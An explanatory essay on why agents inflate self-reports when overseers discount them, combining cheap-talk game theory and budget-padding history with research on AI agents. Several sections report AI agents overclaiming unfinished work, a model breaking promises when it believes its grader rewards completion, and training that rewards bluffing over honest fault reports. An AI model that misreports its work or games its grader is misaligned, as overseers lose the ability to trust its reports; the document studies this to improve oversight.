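# Strategic inflation of self-reports when overseers are known to discount them

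## What is the problem with discounting an agent's own reports?

Much oversight relies on self-reports, the accounts that workers, companies or computer programs give of their own work. Readers who have seen exaggeration before tend to discount these reports, and writers who expect this tend to exaggerate to compensate. Economists have long studied this pattern as a problem of strategic communication. It now matters in practice to people who give long tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work on their own and then report back.

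Suppose an overseer subtracts 20 points from every progress report. If an agent has done 70% of a task and reports 70, the overseer will believe the work is half done. To give the overseer the right figure, the agent has to report 90. Once agents do this, an overseer who stopped subtracting would overestimate their progress by 20 points. The overseer therefore keeps subtracting, and the agents, who know this, keep inflating their reports.

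The same reasoning applies to a discount of any size. If *t* is how much of the work is done and the overseer subtracts *d* from every report, an agent that wants the overseer to believe *t* reports *t* + *d*. An overseer who receives *t* + *d* and wants to know *t* subtracts *d*. This works when *d* is 5, 40 or zero, and at zero agents report *t* and the overseer believes them. But neither side can move from 20 to zero alone, because the overseer would underestimate the work by 20 points if only the agent changed and overestimate it by 20 if only the overseer did.

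The *agent* in this example knows the facts and reports on itself, and the *overseer* reads the report and acts on it. Economists call them sender and receiver. The *true level* is what the agent privately knows, here 70%. The *literal meaning* is what a reader with no reason to doubt the report would take it to mean, here 90%. *Inflation* is the amount by which the literal meaning exceeds the true level, and the *discount* is the amount the overseer subtracts from the literal meaning before acting. An *equilibrium* is a pair of habits, the agent's in reporting and the overseer's in reading, where neither side gains by changing its own habit alone.

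Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list what an AI agent knows that its supervisor does not: the text that has passed through its working memory, the computation inside the model, and any reasoning it does not share. They hold that this private knowledge does no harm while both sides want the same thing. The 20-point case is a partial exception, since the agent wants only to be understood but would be misunderstood if it reported 70.

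If the truth is 70 and the overseer ends up believing 70, it is fair to ask what has gone wrong. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) distinguish lying from deceiving. A sender lies when the message departs from the one that the shared language prescribes, and deceives when the message leaves the receiver with a false belief. The report of 90 is therefore a lie that deceives nobody, while a true report of 70 would mislead because the overseer would discount it. They point out a similar distinction in American securities law, where the regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on the loss that the misstatement caused.

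Still, the arrangement works only while agents inflate their reports by the same amount that overseers subtract. If a newcomer honestly reports 70, the overseer will think it is only at 50. If an agent at 70 reports 90, anyone who takes the report at face value, such as a client it is forwarded to, will believe 90. A single discount also cannot correct agents that inflate by different amounts. Finally, the scale stops at 100. An agent at 85 would need to report 105, so every agent at 80 or above reports 100, and the overseer can no longer tell a task that is 80% done from a finished one.

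### Padded budgets

Frederick Mosher described the same loop in government budgeting in 1954, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why managers pad budgets and build empires* (2019). He wrote that an administrator who expects superiors to cut the estimates pads them beforehand, as far as he can defend them and sometimes further. Mosher added that the expectation of a review may itself encourage padding. Some administrators padded as a favour to the reviewers, who could then announce cuts that did no real damage.

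*The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, describes how American agencies and their budget reviewers anticipated each other's behavior, and Smithies and Wildavsky's encyclopedia article *Budgeting* summarizes the account. Agencies expected cuts, so their working rule was to ask for somewhat more than they hoped to get. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the requests for the president, tended to cut them because agencies pushed so hard. An agency gained nothing by asking for little, since reviewers were likely to accept the low figure without looking into the reasons for it. But an agency that asked for far too much lost the reviewers' confidence and could end up with less than a moderate request would have brought.

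Wildavsky saw some use in a steady pattern of asking and cutting, because it saved everybody work. If agencies suddenly understated their needs, members of Congress would have to find out for themselves which programmes deserved money, and they had no time for that. This is an argument for leaving a stable discount alone.

But budget requests differ from progress reports in two ways. No record shows how much money an agency truly needs, and agencies want to grow as well as to be understood, so they would probably still pad their requests somewhat if the cuts stopped. Wildavsky suggested studying this by fitting simple decision rules to fifteen or twenty years of figures. One rule ties an agency's request to its last appropriation. Another also adjusts for the gap between the agency's previous request and what it received, and this adjustment would show any compensation for past cuts.

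### What could prove a report wrong

An overseer can learn how much to discount an agent's reports only if something later reveals the true level of what the agent reported. How soon that happens depends on what the report is about.

A progress report can be checked promptly against the record of the work it describes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked coding agents to review a set of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. An agent *overclaims* if it reports work that its log shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This test doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. They found misleading reports after most of the incomplete reviews.

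Many progress claims cannot be confirmed or refuted from a log alone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates claims that the records contradict from unsupported claims, which go further than the records and may still be true. In one of its cases, a user asked an agent to repair a database that failed because certain tables were missing. The agent changed the code and reported that the change ensured the tables would exist. The change was real, but it relied on a routine that discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by restarting the server.

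Inflated confidence is harder to detect. If an agent is "90% sure" that a repair works and the repair fails, the agent may still have been right about the odds, so only a series of such statements can show inflation. Suppose that seven out of ten independent claims made at 90% turn out true. An agent that stated its confidence correctly would do that badly, or worse, about 7% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of inflation. Seventy out of a hundred would be strong evidence, because luck almost never produces a shortfall that large. Statements of probability are *calibrated* if they match how often the events happen, and an overseer who tracks enough of them can measure how far an agent's statements are from calibrated.

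With safety reports, even a long series may not be enough. A single counterexample can disprove a claim that a program has no serious fault, or that a system will not do harm, but no number of clean tests can prove it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) is based on this asymmetry. Even a fairly common fault, one that appears in one run out of a hundred, escapes 300 random tests about one time in twenty. An overseer who discounts a safety claim too little may not discover the mistake until there is an accident, and one who discounts it too much may never discover the mistake.

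### Where the inflation comes from

The same 20 points can have quite different origins, and what a discount does to them depends on the origin.

The agent may be honestly mistaken. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on practical work with AI agents, mentions cases in which one AI got a key fact wrong, apparently because another AI's write-up had misled it. If an agent's errors consistently make its reports 20 points too high, subtracting 20 corrects them. The agent will not inflate further in response, because it does not write with the subtraction in mind. Access to the record would be better still. Penalties might make the agent check more carefully, but they cannot make it withdraw an exaggeration it has not noticed.

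An agent that deliberately exaggerates chooses its report based on how it expects the reader to respond. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test AI models for this kind of behavior. The method trains two copies of one model on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and the other learns that it rewards honesty. Both then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, a gap that honest error or a fixed habit would not explain. The model came from a training run without safety training, and the test involved a promise rather than a reported percentage,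 so the result does not measure inflation directly. But it does show a model fitting its conduct to what it believes the grader rewards. If such an agent learns that its reports will be discounted by 20 points, it has a reason to add 20 points, so the remedy has to change what the overseer rewards.

Training can also select for inflated reports without any intent on the agent's part. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the relative rewards for two answers can be enough to cause inflation. Bottman and Oblomkov had models judge whether short programs were correct. The answer "correct" received a reward *b* with no check. The answer "buggy" received *r*, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If a model finds such an input with probability *p*, then on a buggy program the honest answer receives *pr* on average, while bluffing by answering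 "correct" always receives *b*. Bluffing should therefore spread when *b* > *pr*. One of their models started with *p* = 0.735, so even equal rewards for the two answers would favour bluffing.

The prediction held up well. No run with *pr* above *b* ended with honesty collapsed, though a few runs with *pr* slightly below *b* also avoided collapse because the models got better at finding faults during training. Raising the reward for fault-finding does not fully solve the problem, because when *pr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a simpler logic task, a probe that the researchers had fitted before training could still read the right answer inside a model whose honesty had collapsed. The model still had the information, but its training had stopped rewarding reports that used it.

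Graders that read prose can create the same habit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed, as training went on, to have met the grading criteria, even where the required derivation was missing. The AI judge could still give these answers high marks. The researchers regraded such answers under a rule that gave no credit for the claim alone and required the judge to quote the passage that met each criterion. Yang and colleagues warn that if an evaluator credits coding agents for reporting success rather than for their work, training on its marks may reinforce the exaggeration.

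Redwood Research attributes most of the overselling it describes to learned habits of this kind. The best evidence for this is that two older Claude models would declare a large task finished when it was not, yet when the user asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not. An agent that believed its own report would have said yes, and presumably a determined deceiver would have too. But this is one user's experience, and the essay leaves open how far the models "knew".

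When inflation is a trained habit, the effect of a discount depends on when it is applied. Subtracting 20 points from a finished model's reports improves the overseer's estimate, as long as the model does not adapt. But if the grader subtracts 20 points during training and rewards the model according to the reduced figure, training will favour models that claim more, and the loop of inflation and discounting returns even though no agent has reasoned about it. Training may also turn one source of inflation into another. In the o3 experiment, an earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time in one condition and 24% in the other, so the model became more sensitive to the grader as training continued.

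An overseer can test which source is at work by showing the agent the record and seeing whether it corrects itself, or by changing what the agent believes about the overseer's rule and seeing whether its report changes. The second test is hard to run on a capable model, because a model that reads a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that did, so they instilled the beliefs through training instead.

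## If claims cost nothing, why would anyone inflate them?

In the 20-point example, the agent wanted only to be understood, so any discount worked as long as both sides expected it. Communication is harder when the agent wants the overseer to think somewhat better of its work than the facts warrant. Economists study the simplest form of this conflict as *cheap talk*, meaning claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

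In the model, one agent learns its true level *t*, a number between 0 and 1, and sends one message to an overseer. The overseer knows beforehand only how likely each level is. After reading the message, it settles on an estimate *a*, which determines what happens next. In the version that most later work uses, all levels are equally likely, the overseer loses (*a* − *t*)² and the agent loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². The overseer therefore wants the estimate to equal *t*, and the agent wants it to be higher than *t* by *b*. Both sides know *b*, which is called the agent's *bias*.

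With *b* = 0.05, an agent that has done 50% of a task wants the overseer to believe it has done 55%. It doesn't want the overseer to believe it has done 90%, perhaps because the next task would then arrive too soon.

### Why exact reports fail

Suppose agents report their exact levels and the overseer believes them. An agent at 0.50 then gains by reporting 0.55, and others gain in the same way. Once the overseer learns of this and subtracts 0.05, a report of 0.55 produces an estimate of 0.50, so the agent reports 0.60 instead. If the discount rises to 0.10, the agent reports 0.65. In general, an agent that faces a discount of *d* reports *t* + *d* + *b*, but the correct discount for that report is *d* + *b*. No discount satisfies both sides unless *b* is zero, as in the 20-point example.

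A cleverer code would not help, because if every level has its own report, in whatever words, the agent at 0.50 can send the report for 0.55 without penalty. Some levels therefore have to share a report. Crawford and Sobel proved that the scale always splits into intervals, and a report reveals only which interval contains the true level. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some statements in their proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

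### Why coarse claims survive

The first case has two claims, "low" for levels under some cut-off *x* and "high" for the rest. The overseer's best estimates are the midpoints of the two intervals, *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2. An agent at the cut-off must be indifferent between the claims, so the estimate it wants, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between those midpoints. This gives *x* = (1 − 4*b*)/2, which is 0.4 when *b* = 0.05. The overseer then estimates 0.2 after "low" and 0.7 after "high".

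An agent at 0.3, for example, wants an estimate of 0.35. Saying "low" produces an estimate 0.15 below that, and saying "high" produces one 0.35 above it, so the agent says "low". It would exaggerate by 0.05 if it could, but saying "high" would exaggerate by far too much.

When there are more claims, the same condition holds at every cut-off and makes each interval 4*b* wider than the one below, as Kartik (2008) sets out in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. With *b* = 0.05, the widths grow by 0.2 each time. Three intervals fit, with widths of 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15, so the cut-offs fall at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals cannot fit because even if the first had no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the whole scale.

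The most informative equilibrium therefore has three claims, for levels from 0 to 2/15, from 2/15 to 7/15, and from 7/15 to 1. The overseer responds to them by estimating the level at about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73, respectively. The highest claim is the vaguest, since an agent that is half done sends the same report as one that has finished.

Without a report, the overseer's best estimate is always 0.5, and the typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 0.29. The error falls to 0.15 with two possible claims and to 0.13 with three. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out in *Noisy talk* that the agent's expected loss in this case equals the overseer's plus *b*², so before the true level is known, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most claims.

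Both the agent and the overseer would do better still if the agent were completely honest. The agent's expected loss would then be *b*², or 0.0025, compared with about 0.018 with three claims. The agent would therefore commit to honesty in advance if it could. But once it knows its true level, it gains by reporting a slightly higher one, and the overseer knows this.

A larger bias *b* allows fewer distinct claims. An equilibrium with *N* claims exists only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. This allows up to seven claims at *b* = 0.01 but only two at *b* = 0.2, where "low" covers just the bottom tenth of the scale. At *b* = 1/4, claims no longer carry any information. An agent that has done no work then wants an estimate of 0.25, but the overseer would estimate 0 if it admitted this and 0.5 if it made the same claim as everyone else. Both are 0.25 away from the estimate it wants, so it is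 indifferent, and any agent with slightly more to show prefers to make the same claim as the others.

The figure of 1/4 is specific to evenly spread levels and squared losses, but it is uncomfortably low. An agent that wants a half-finished job to pass for three-quarters finished can't convey any information to the overseer by talk alone. The same is true of a worker whose pay rises with the overseer's estimate of progress, because no estimate is too high for that worker.

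### Reports that everyone ignores

At *b* = 1/4, only a *babbling* equilibrium remains. Agents send reports unrelated to their true levels, for instance by all writing "100% done", and the overseer sticks to 0.5 regardless of the report. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, because the reports contain no information the overseer could use, and an agent can't influence an overseer who ignores reports.

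Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of this kind, as the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. With *b* = 0.05 there are three equilibria, which use one, two and three claims respectively. An overseer may therefore be right to ignore reports and still be worse off than one whose agents use three claims.

There is some reason to expect reports to be more informative than babbling where the bias permits it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that agents with higher levels never make lower claims. Under a standard regularity condition, eliminating inferior strategies step by step then leaves a single informative equilibrium. The two sides also reach this equilibrium if each keeps adjusting to what the other last did. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which allows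 all agents to write "100% done" but rules out writing numbers at random.

### What does "excellent" mean?

So far the model explains why reports lose information, but not why they sound too good. The table gives the three-claim equilibrium in two wordings, both made up for illustration.

| True level | Overseer's estimate | Plain wording | Inflated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | "at most 13% done" | "80% done" |
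| 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | "13% to 47% done" | "90% done" |
| 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | "at least 47% done" | "100% done" |

Agents who use the plain wording tell the truth, though not all of it. With the inflated wording, every agent exaggerates except one that has finished. Yet the overseer forms the same estimates in both cases, both sides get the same payoffs, and neither gains by changing its habit. Sobel (2019) states in *Lying and Deception in Games* that, in general, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if agents swap the messages one for one and the overseer swaps its readings to match. So every outcome in Sobel and Crawford's model can arise from truthful reports, and every informative one can also arise from dishonest reports.

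"Excellent" can therefore come to mean "average" with no change in what anybody learns or does. Blume and colleagues write that deception and language inflation "have no content" in their model, which also gives messages no intrinsic meaning. Kartik treats this as a shortcoming of pure cheap talk, because inflated language plainly exists. His example is stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their firm has an underwriting relationship with it.

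Under this result, the bias determines how much information the reports lose, and an overseer cannot infer that loss from their tone. A team that writes "at least 47% done" hides exactly as much as a team that writes "100% done".

Even a little structure in the language can bring inflation back. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Kartik and Sobel, 2010), an earlier paper whose results went into the 2022 one, requires only that claims have an order, so that agents at higher levels never make lower claims and higher claims never lead to lower estimates. An agent that has finished its task then cannot lose by making the highest claim available. Repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse leaves only the highest claims in use. On a scale of whole percentages, the three claims in the table would become 98, 99 and 100, and they would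 fool nobody.

### What ties words to their literal meanings

The order of the claims is a thin sort of meaning. Three things can tie words down more firmly.

One possible explanation is a lying cost, meaning that the agent is worse off the further its report departs from the truth, whether because of penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures or plain dislike of lying. The two wordings in the table are then no longer equivalent, since an agent at 0.1 loses a lot by writing "80% done" and nothing by writing "at most 13% done". Kartik shows that adding a lying cost does produce inflated language.

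Credulous overseers, who take reports at face value, have a similar effect. If an agent at 0.1 wants an estimate of 0.15 but reports "80% done", a credulous overseer will estimate 0.8. The agent doesn't know which kind of overseer will read its report, so it has to consider the literal meaning of its claim. Kartik calculates that a probability *q* of meeting a credulous overseer acts like a lying cost of weight *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), or 1/9 if one overseer in ten is credulous. But the claim that minimizes this cost is *t* + *b*, because that is what the agent would like a credulous reader to believe, so credulity still rewards a modest exaggeration.

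A shared convention is the weakest tie of the three. Sobel lists three conditions for people to use a language literally: they must agree on what the words mean, correctly expect how others will use them, and in fact use them that way. The first two conditions do not guarantee the third. Everyone who writes and reads letters of recommendation may know the dictionary meaning of "outstanding" and also know that nobody uses it that way. Words probably drift less in meaning when they also matter outside the relationship. A coding agent and its overseer could in principle let "I opened all 40 files" mean that the agent opened 30, but anyone else who saw the report would take it literally.

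### Lies that deceive nobody

Once words have accepted meanings, we can ask whether an inflated report is a lie. Under Sobel's definition, a message whose accepted meaning is "the true level lies in this set" is a lie if the true level lies outside the set, and it is the whole truth if the set contains only the true level. The definition doesn't refer to the reader or to the speaker's motives.

Sobel defines deception by comparing what the overseer believes after a message with what the overseer would have believed after a different one. A message is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a mixture of the beliefs another available message would have produced and beliefs that give the true level zero probability. The agent could therefore have sent a message that led the overseer to consider the true level more likely.

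These definitions give the same result as Bertomeu and Cheynel's on the 20-point example. The report of 90 is a lie but not a deception, because no other message could have left the overseer better informed. Sobel gives as examples sellers who praise their goods and referees who overstate a candidate's abilities, and notes that people sometimes call such claims "puffery" when the audience fully expects and discounts them. The honest report of 70 does deceive the overseer, since 90 would have conveyed the truth exactly, and a report of 90 deceives a credulous client.

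Reports can also do harm without deceiving. In the three-claim equilibrium, an agent whose true level is 0.48 makes the top claim, and the overseer estimates 0.73. The middle claim would have led to an estimate of 0.30, which is closer to the truth. Sobel calls a message damaging if another one would have led the overseer to a better decision. With *b* = 0.05, this happens at about one level in ten, just above each cut-off. The top claim is not deceptive under the main definition, because the middle claim would have ruled out the true level. Sobel allows that deception could instead be defined by distance from the truth, and by that definition the agent at 0.48 does deceive.

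Correct expectations do not always prevent deception. Sobel describes an equilibrium in which agents in the high state always say so, while those in the low state sometimes claim to be in the high one. Suppose half of all tasks are finished, and agents report every finished task as finished but also report unfinished tasks as finished half the time. An overseer who hears "finished" should then believe it with probability 2/3. That discount is correct on average. But when the task is unfinished, the false report leads the overseer to assign the truth a probability of only 1/3, whereas an honest report would have made the overseer certain of it, so the false report is both a lie and a deception.

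## How do inflated claims and discounting settle into an equilibrium?

A lying cost gives the loop of inflation and discounting a place to stop, and a little algebra finds it.

Suppose that the agent inflates its report by *i* points and the overseer subtracts *d*. An agent at *t* then reports *t* + *i*, and the overseer estimates *t* + *i* − *d*. The agent wants an estimate of *t* + *b*, so it misses by *i* − *d* − *b*. It loses the square of that miss, as before, and also pays *k* times the square of its inflation:

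loss = (*i* − *d* − *b*)² + *k* × *i*²

Each extra point of inflation brings the estimate closer to what the agent wants, but costs more than the point before it. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at

*i* = (*b* + *d*)/(1 + *k*)

The overseer's estimate is correct only if *d* equals *i*. Replacing *d* by *i* in the last equation gives *i*(1 + *k*) = *b* + *i*, and therefore

*i* = *d* = *b*/*k*

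With *b* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the agent inflates by 20 points and the overseer subtracts 20. This is the only equilibrium amount, unlike in the opening example, where any amount would have worked.

### How the two sides get there

If an overseer starts by taking reports at face value, the agent's best inflation is 10/1.5, or 6.7 points. Once the overseer notices and subtracts 6.7, the agent's best inflation rises to 16.7/1.5, or 11.1. Over the next four rounds it rises to 14.1, 16.0, 17.4 and 18.2. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap to 20, so inflation approaches 20 without passing it.

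In general, each round multiplies the gap to the resting point by 1/(1 + *k*), so a low lying cost slows the approach as well as putting the resting point further away. At *k* = 0.1, the resting point is 100 points, and four rounds cover less than a third of the distance. At *k* = 0, the cheap-talk case, inflation never stops rising.

Inflation settles at 20 wherever the overseer starts. If the overseer begins by subtracting 50, the agent inflates by 40, then by 33.3, then by 28.9, gradually approaching 20. If the overseer begins by ignoring reports altogether, the agent reports honestly, because inflating would only leave it worse off. Once the overseer sees that the reports are honest and believes them, the agent inflates by 6.7, and the inflation then rises towards 20. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove for a related model, in which the agent always wants a higher estimate, that the process converges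 from both full belief and complete scepticism.

The formula also applies to agents that only want to be understood. For them *b* is zero, so *b*/*k* is zero too. With *k* = 0.5, such an agent responds to a discount of 20 points by inflating its report by 13.3. If the overseer finds out after each round how much agents have been inflating, it can lower the discount to 13.3, the agent then inflates by 8.9, and the inflation keeps shrinking toward zero. A discount that lasts for years where something deters lying is therefore some evidence that agents are biased or that the overseer has stopped checking.

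### Paying for a lie that fools nobody

In equilibrium, an agent whose true value is 60 reports 80, and the overseer estimates 60. The agent wanted an estimate of 70, so it loses 10² = 100 for missing that target and another 0.5 × 20² = 200 for inflating its report. If the agent could promise to be honest and be believed, the estimate would still be 60, but the agent would lose only the 100.

Yet the agent can't avoid the loss of 200 by reporting honestly while the overseer still discounts. If it reports 60, the overseer subtracts 20 as usual and estimates 40, which is 30 points below what the agent wants, for a loss of 900. Reporting 79 or 81 instead of 80 also leaves the agent worse off, raising its total loss from 300 to 301.5. Kartik compares this to Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers pay for schooling that teaches them nothing because employers would think less of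 them without it.

Inflation did help the agent at first. Its total loss was 33 in the opening round, when the overseer believed everything. The loss rose to 93 in the second round and 149 in the third, by which time the agent was already worse off than if it had reported honestly and been believed.

When *k* is lower, the agent inflates so much more that its total lying cost rises. The wasted part of that cost is *k* × (*b*/*k*)², which equals *b*²/*k*. It is 1,000 at *k* = 0.1 and 20 at *k* = 5, where the agent inflates by only 2 points. Bertomeu and Cheynel get the same result in their version when lying costs are the only restraint. The agent would therefore favor heavier penalties on itself, provided that they applied to everyone whose reports the overseer interprets in the same way.

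### When the scale runs out

So far, every agent has had room to inflate its report. Kartik works out what happens when agents can inflate no further, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which all levels are equally likely.

The bottom of the scale matters first. An agent that has done nothing has no reason to inflate in order to avoid being taken for something worse, so it claims 0. Agents slightly above it have to inflate a little to set themselves apart, and those above them have to inflate more. Suppose an agent at *t* claims *c*. If it copies the claim of an agent slightly higher up, by a small step *s*, its loss from the overseer's estimate falls by about 2*bs*. Its lying cost rises by 2*k*(*c* − *t*) times the increase in the claim. Neither copying upward nor copying downward pays if these are equal, which means that claims must rise by *b*/[*k*(*c* − *t*)] for each unit of true level. Starting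 from a claim of 0 at level 0, Kartik solves this as

exp(−*kc*/*b*) = 1 − (*k*/*b*)(*c* − *t*)

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The overseer needs the equation the other way round, to get from a claim back to a level:

*t* = *c* − (*b*/*k*)(1 − exp(−*kc*/*b*))

Everything after the minus sign is the discount. It is zero for a claim of 0 and approaches *b*/*k* as claims increase, so the simple formula describes agents far from the bottom.

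At the top, agents run out of claims. Take *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. By this equation, an agent at 0.57 already has to claim 1, and nothing is left for anyone higher. Kartik proves that this happens at every lying cost, however heavy. Some agents must therefore share the top claim, and in practice the sharing starts below 0.57, because an overseer who hears "1" estimates the average level of everyone who says it. At the cutoff *x*, an agent is indifferent between its own inflated claim *c* and the top claim:

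*b*² + *k*(*c* − *x*)² = [(1 + *x*)/2 − *x* − *b*]² + *k*(1 − *x*)²

The left side is its loss when the overseer correctly estimates *x*. The right side is its loss when it claims 1 and the overseer estimates the midpoint of the range from *x* to 1. Solving this together with the equation for the claim gives a cutoff of 0.39 and a claim of 0.79 at that cutoff, where both losses are about 0.41.

| True level | Claim | Overseer's estimate |
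|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Above 0.39 | 1 | 0.70 |

In Kartik's equilibrium, nobody makes a claim between 0.79 and 1. The overseer would attribute such a claim to an agent whose true value is 0.39, so it would carry a larger penalty than a claim of 0.79 and bring no more benefit.

Agents that have finished lose the most from the pile-up at the top. They truthfully claim 1, but the overseer estimates 0.70. An agent just above the cutoff also claims 1 and gets the same estimate, which is about 0.30 too high. The estimate matches the group's average, but it is wrong for nearly every agent in the group.

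Even so, these reports are worth having. The overseer's typical error is 0.14, against 0.29 with no reports, and at this bias cheap talk would convey nothing at all. How much the overseer learns depends on the lying cost, as these figures for *b* = 0.5 show:

| Lying cost *k* | Cutoff | Estimate after a claim of 1 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
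| 1 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

At *k* = 0.25, everyone claims 1. An agent whose true value is 0 incurs a lying penalty of 0.25 and gets the estimate it wants, 0.5. If it tells the truth, it avoids that penalty but misses its target by 0.5, for an equal loss of 0.25. It is therefore indifferent between the two, while agents with higher values strictly prefer to claim 1. Kartik's general condition for everyone to claim the maximum is that *b* be at least *k* + 1/4, so *k* = 0.25 is the exact boundary here.

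When the bias is small and the lying cost is very small, all agents may claim the maximum and still convey some information. Kartik allows agents to add costless remarks to their claims, and these remarks work like cheap talk. Suppose the earlier three-claim example, where *b* = 0.05, also has a lying cost of 0.002. In one equilibrium, all agents write "100% done", and three different remarks separate them into the same three intervals as before.

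Other equilibria are possible in principle, so Kartik justifies studying this kind with two assumptions. The first is that higher claims never lead to lower estimates. The second is that an overseer who sees an unexpected claim attributes it to the agent that would gain from it under the widest range of responses. In every equilibrium that meets both conditions, agents below a cutoff make inflated claims that still reveal the truth exactly, while agents above it all make the highest claim. The agent exactly at the cutoff may be an exception.

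The same equilibrium can survive when agents are allowed to decline to give a figure. Kartik shows that it does if agents want the highest estimate they can get and the overseer treats silence as a level of 0. An agent then does at least as well by stating its true level, so no agent gains by staying silent. The overseer treats a vague claim such as "between 60% and 100% done" the same way as its lowest figure, 60%.

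### Scales with no top

Claims pile up at the top of a scale because the scale has a maximum. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies scales with no upper limit, such as a forecast of a share price. On these scales, every true level can have its own inflated claim, so an overseer who knows how agents inflate can work out the truth exactly, as long as agents have some disincentive to lie, however small.

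If such a scale starts at 0, inflation grows from 0 toward *b*/*k* as the agent's true value rises. With *b* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, an agent at 4 inflates by about 10 points, one at 13 by 15, and one at 41 by 19. The flat discount of 20 is therefore nearly right for most agents but badly wrong for those near 0. An overseer who applied it to everyone would read an honest report of 0 as −20.

A cap on this scale affects only the agents near it. If the scale stops at 100, the cutoff under Kartik's equations is 76. Agents at 76 claim 96, and everyone above them claims 100, which the overseer takes to mean 88. If the scale stops at 1,000 instead, this pile-up still covers only the top 24 points, which is 2.4% of the scale rather than 24%. Kartik and colleagues remark that the pile-up becomes negligible relative to the scale as the scale grows. The same bias and lying cost therefore do far more damage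 to a five-point rating than to an account of hours worked.

Allowing claims above the highest possible level would also help. Kartik notes that agents can separate fully on a bounded range of levels if the scale of claims extends beyond what the top agent would naturally say and the penalty for lying is large enough. In the example with *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, allowing claims up to 1.47 would be enough. But people seem unlikely to accept "147% done" as the proper way to report a finished task, and the calculation assumes that the penalty for lying applies to absurd claims at the usual rate.

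An overseer might also give up on reports and let the agent decide. In the 100-point example, the agent would then act as if the true level were 10 points higher than it is. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information. Here the typical error is 10 points under delegation and 18 with the best cheap talk. Kartik finds that lying costs reverse this ranking. With *k* = 0.5, reports leave a typical error of 3 points, and his numerical results favour reports over delegation at every bias when *k* is at least 1/4.

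### Credulous overseers as a lying cost

The chance of meeting a credulous overseer acts like a lying cost, and the agent's average loss shows why. If *q* is the probability of meeting one, that loss is

(1 − *q*)(*i* − *d* − *b*)² + *q*(*i* − *b*)²

Dividing by 1 − *q* doesn't change which *i* is best, and it leaves (*i* − *d* − *b*)² + [*q*/(1 − *q*)](*i* − *b*)². This is the original formula with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), except that the second term is smallest when *i* is *b* instead of zero. If one overseer in three is credulous, *k* is 0.5.

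The equilibrium inflation is *b*/*q*, which equals *b* + *b*/*k*. With *b* = 10 and *q* = 1/3, it is 30 points. Overseers who know about the inflation subtract 30 and get the truth. A credulous overseer overestimates by 30, which is 20 points more than the agent wants, and that excess keeps the agent from inflating further.

Agents inflate their claims more when fewer overseers are credulous. If only one in ten is credulous, inflation rises to 100 points, and the agent's average loss, which Kartik and colleagues give as *b*²(1/*q* − 1), rises from 200 to 900. This holds even if no overseer is credulous, as long as the agent thinks the overseer might be.

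The agent avoids the loss if many people read the same report and it cares only about their average estimate. Inflation is again 30 points when a third of the readers are credulous. The credulous third estimate *t* + 30 and the others estimate *t*, so the average is *t* + 10, which is what the agent wanted. The whole loss falls on the credulous third. Kartik and colleagues apply this to stock analysts with a conflict of interest. A firm whose exaggerations fooled nobody would choose to remove the conflict, but a firm that profits from credulous investors may have to be forced to separate its research from its investment banking.

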